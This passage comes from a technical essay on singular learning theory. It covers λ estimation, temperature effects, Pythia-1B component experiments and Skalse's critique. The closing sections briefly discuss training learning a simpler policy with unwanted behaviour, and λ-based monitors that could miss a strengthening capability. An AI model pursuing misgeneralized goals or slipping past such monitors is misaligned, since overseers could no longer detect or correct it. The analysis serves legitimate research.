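bits per weight = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

This formula can't explain the observed fits. With λ = 300, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, it gives 0.0000003 bits per weight, so doubling λ would make no detectable difference to rounding. The formula leaves out a constant that could be much larger, but then that constant, rather than λ, would determine compressibility. The fits therefore show that the estimate tracks compressibility during training, but they don't confirm the proposed reason. The accompanying theorem, which relates λ to the length of a code for the data, also assumes a realizable model.

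### Components of a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues also asked whether the estimate identifies the parts of a network that do a particular job. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings such as ( [ ] ). They used interventions, without complexity estimates, to identify 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components as the ones that carry out the task. They then measured all 144 at 154 points in training. They determined how much a component mattered by setting its output to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed.

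At the end of training, the estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as their importance, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical order). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. A component can be tightly constrained on artificial strings and matter little elsewhere, so a complexity estimate for a component should also be reported with the inputs used to measure it.

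The temperature changes what the estimate measures. By the formula for a quadratic loss, it depends on the curvatures and on the ratio nβ/γ. When the ratio is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures. When the ratio is large, it counts the directions with a curvature above γ/(nβ). Ji and colleagues compared changes in both quantities with changes in each component's importance between neighbouring checkpoints:

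| Quantity | Typical correlation, 26 task components | Typical correlation, other 118 components |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures (small nβ/γ) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of directions (large nβ/γ) | 0.09 | 0.47 |

A component can become more important without changing the count. Suppose its output is sθ, where θ is its only weight and equals 1 after training, and the noise variance is 1. Then λ is 1/2 for any positive s. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 nats, so raising s from 1 to 10 increases this effect from 0.5 to 50 nats without constraining any new direction.

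Much of the sum's correlation reflects a shared trend, because the components' sums rose and fell together across most of the network. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's sum with the typical importance of all components instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. The same substitution reduced the count's correlation from 0.40 to 0.13. A small ratio therefore tracks overall change better, while a large ratio gives a more specific signal about each component.

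### Whether rankings survive a change of temperature

For the 26 task components, the sum and the count have very different correlations with importance. These correlations would be equal if the sum and the count ranked the changes in the same order, so in this model the ranking of changes depends on the temperature.

The ranking of two whole networks can also reverse. Suppose both have quadratic losses and γ = 1. Network A has ten directions with curvature 1, and network B has a hundred with curvature 0.001. All other directions are flat, so the true λ is 5 for A and 50 for B.

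| nβ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 110 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 72,000 | 5.0 | 49 |

Network B looks simpler than network A at nβ = 30 but five times as complex as A at nβ = 1,000. Both values of nβ appear in published work, and using the same value for both networks does not prevent this reversal.

For quadratic losses, B's estimate is at least as high as A's at every temperature if, for every level of curvature, B has at least as many directions above that level as A has. The example doesn't meet this condition because A has more directions with a curvature above 0.001. Researchers who can't compute the curvatures can repeat the estimate over a wide range of nβ and report where the order changes.

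Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on β. They consider β = 1/log n the only principled choice but could not get stable estimates with it. They therefore compared estimates only within one model, under fixed settings, and hypothesized that the temperature does not distort comparisons between stages of training. Ji and colleagues' results are a reason to test that hypothesis.

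### A clear assumption or a free parameter

The case for tempering is that every measurement of volume needs a tolerance. The true λ describes the limit of zero tolerance, which no finite data set can reach. A stated nβ makes the tolerance explicit, lets others repeat the measurement, and gives the sampler a distribution it can explore reliably.

The argument against it is that a researcher can choose the tolerance that gives the answer they want. In the example above, someone who wanted to show that B is simple could choose nβ = 30, someone who wanted to show the opposite could choose 1,000, and both could truthfully say that their sampler was stable. Even an honest choice of nβ for stability sets the scale for reasons unrelated to the claim.

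This objection is strong against a single number, but a full curve largely avoids it. If the ranking holds from nβ = 30 to 72,000, the choice of value within that range does not matter. Fixing the settings before looking at the comparison, as Ji and colleagues did, also helps because it prevents picking a favourable value, although the fixed value may still be unsuitable.

### Measuring changes in behaviour instead of loss

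Ji and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of the network with altered weights, rather than the loss on real data. Any change in the predictions then counts, whether it makes them better or worse. The trained weights are an exact minimum, because the divergence is zero there and can't be negative.

The behavioural divergence avoids the problem of misspecification by comparing the model's predictions with those of the trained network instead of with the truth. The model contains the trained network, so relatively finite variance holds automatically. In the earlier parabola model, where the predicted means are w and w², the behavioural divergence from w = 0 is ½(w² + w⁴). The behavioural λ is therefore 1/2 whatever the truth is, whereas the λ based on the loss drops to 1/4 at c = 1/2.

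The behavioural version of λ measures how tightly the network's predictions constrain its weights, so it suits studying how the network works. But a Bayesian learner responds to the loss on real data and would not distinguish between two behaviours with equal losses, so a low behavioural λ is not direct evidence of what such a learner would prefer.

### What a Bayesian learner would prefer

The earlier comparison of two solutions showed that which one the posterior prefers depends on the exponent. The temperature used to estimate λ is usually not the exponent of the learner in question, so reporting that temperature isn't enough to determine which solution the learner's posterior prefers. The free energy also contains terms that do not grow with n, and these can be enormous in a large network.

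For a regular model, Lau and colleagues write the free energy as

n × loss + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H,

plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of curvatures. Suppose two minima have the same loss, but in the second the curvature is 1% higher in each of a million directions. The last term is then higher by ½ × 1,000,000 × ln 1.01, or about 4,975 nats. With a million observations, a difference of 100 in λ is worth only 1,382 nats. A difference in curvature that leaves λ unchanged can thus outweigh a large difference in λ.

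Vaintrob's general objection to singular learning theory (SLT), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that its errors on finite data could be very large because networks have so many weights. The errors could perhaps be exponentially large in something like the number of weights. He accepts that the theory is exact when the data are unlimited. The theory also relies on flat directions staying exactly flat as data accumulate.

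A defender of the theory replied to a similar objection that only experiments can show how much data the theory needs. The defender said that the formula had worked surprisingly well at small sample sizes in a toy network, but that it was not yet known whether the same would be true of large language models. This is fair, but it leaves the claim about Bayesian preference unsupported for large language models, the networks that matter most.

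### Prediction on new data

Joar Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize, or predict well on data they did not train on. A network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and do well on new ones. The same network could also have fitted random labels, so an explanation of generalization has to show why it finds the solution that works on new images.

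In the comments, the mathematician Patrick Forré pointed out that the theory does include a generalization result: a Bayesian learner's expected excess log-loss is λ/n. This formula is of little use for most comparisons between networks. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 100 in λ changes the expected loss by 0.002 nats, and a loss difference of 0.1 nats would require a difference of 5,000 in λ. The formula also applies only to Bayesian averages, not to single trained networks.

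Skalse also objects that results of this kind describe the limit of unlimited data, where older theorems already guarantee that almost any reasonable learning method generalizes. A theory needs to explain why neural networks succeed with little data relative to their flexibility.

A defender of the theory replied that, under conditions such as relatively finite variance, it comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all. The defender conceded that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, and Skalse agreed that this was the point of the criticism. The ResNet18 results don't explain this either, because they show that lower estimates of λ went with higher accuracy in one setting, not that λ caused the improvement.

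### Gradient training and Bayesian sampling

Training adjusts one setting of the weights step by step, while a posterior is a distribution over all settings. Skalse does not regard this difference as a serious objection to the theory. The post cites results suggesting that training has much the same effect as drawing random weights until a network fits the data. Such sampling is a form of Bayesian inference, and it finds solutions more often when they occupy more volume in weight space. If training resembles it, volume would also predict which solutions training finds.

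Another commenter thought the difference between training and sampling was "much more important than many people realize", and gave the example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Networks trained on this task sometimes memorise the answers even though they can learn the general rule. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would also sometimes find the memorising solution, and asked whether training finds it more often than the theory predicts. That is the right test, because both views are consistent with training sometimes finding each solution.

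Urdshals and colleagues describe a comparison by Chen and others in a toy network. As a Bayesian learner received more data, the loss fell and λ rose. The same happened as gradient training took more steps. The Bayesian case has a mature theory, but for training the pattern is only an observation. Similar stages also don't show that the two processes would reach the same final solution.

The ResNet18 experiment is evidence that training need not find solutions that are typical under the posterior. A Bayesian posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on step size or batch size. Lau and colleagues held the data and the network fixed, yet different step sizes led to solutions with different estimates of λ. At most one of those outcomes can match the typical solution under the posterior. If larger steps do favour solutions with a lower λ, the explanation has to include the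 training method. Changing β in a sampler cannot explain the effect, because β plays no part in training.

### Simple for the network or simple as a function

A low λ means that many weight settings produce nearly the same result. It doesn't follow that the result is a simple function, and this is Skalse's main objection. The post illustrates it with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

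Among the curves through (1, 1), the constant f(x) = 1 is intuitively the simplest. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the model is biased towards a needlessly complex curve.

The conclusion about the bias is right, but the reason is the multiplicity, the second number in the volume law, rather than λ. If there are enough different inputs to determine the curve, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its true value is zero or one, so λ is 5/2 for both curves. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the volume near x⁴ is larger by a factor that grows as the fourth power of log(1/ε).

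The earlier example by Lau and colleagues, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), illustrates the same point with λ itself. Near w = 0, the model differs from the lookup table f₂ by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the excess loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, the difference from the simple function f₁ is proportional to 1 − w, which gives the usual λ of 1/2. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, 56% of its values make the model at least 99% lookup table, while only 0.13% make it at least 99% simple function. Tempering changes how strongly the loss counts but not which weights produce which function, so no temperature removes this bias.

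Lau and colleagues built this example partly in reply to Skalse, and they accept the objection. Because λ is relative to a particular model, saying that the model favors functions with a low λ is nearly circular. But they suspect that real networks are less arbitrary than the example, because a network's weights define an internal procedure, much as source code does, instead of blending two ready-made functions. λ might then track a more general kind of simplicity across many networks. They have not established this, and offer it as a direction for research.

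One commenter sketched a reason to expect such a link. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data, and we fit a network with four. The spare unit can be switched off in many ways, which makes λ lower than it would be if the true network also had four units. Data from smaller networks would therefore be easier for networks of this kind to learn. Skalse replied that this helps only if small networks describe the real world well.

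Both sides in that discussion expected λ and simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse's explanation of generalization assumes that most weight settings of a neural network compute simple functions, and Skalse argues that this assumption makes singular learning theory unnecessary. That goes slightly too far, because we cannot tell from the assumption how much volume a particular trained solution occupies, and λ helps to measure that. But estimates of λ alone cannot establish its link to simplicity, which has to come from facts about neural networks.

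### The argument that training favours simple solutions

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, people draw opposite conclusions from the supposed preference for simplicity. Some hope that training finds the simple rule behind the examples, so the system will behave as intended in new situations. Others worry that a simpler policy with unwanted behaviour may score well in training and be learned instead of the intended one. The work on regret described earlier uses the free-energy formula to argue for this second view.

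Singular learning theory supports neither version without further evidence. A description such as "head for the corner" may be shorter than "find the cheese", but the length of a description does not determine λ, and Skalse's objection applies to anyone who infers λ from it. Estimating λ for both policies, as the regret experiment did, avoids that inference. One would still have to know the difference in loss or regret and the amount of data, and have evidence that training chooses between the policies as a Bayesian learner would.

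The hopeful version has another gap, because good behaviour in new situations requires the network's inductive biases to match the situations people care about, which depends on the world as well as the network. Skalse thinks that understanding these biases better would be very useful for alignment, but would look for that understanding in how weights determine functions.

Other uses in safety don't need a theory of what training tends to produce. For example, Urdshals and colleagues suggest that limits on compression could show how much information someone would have to copy to steal a particular capability. This would require an accurate measure of how compressible the capability itself is, because much of a language model's capacity goes to memorised text that the capability may not need.

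The defender who separated the two questions about generalization thought the theory was most useful for detecting when new structure forms during training. Such monitoring only has to compare successive versions of one network under fixed settings. Ji and colleagues' results show some promise for this use, since changes in the sum of curvatures followed changes in importance. But the count of directions hardly changed as the components that did the task grew, so a monitor that used a large nβ/γ could miss a capability as it became stronger.
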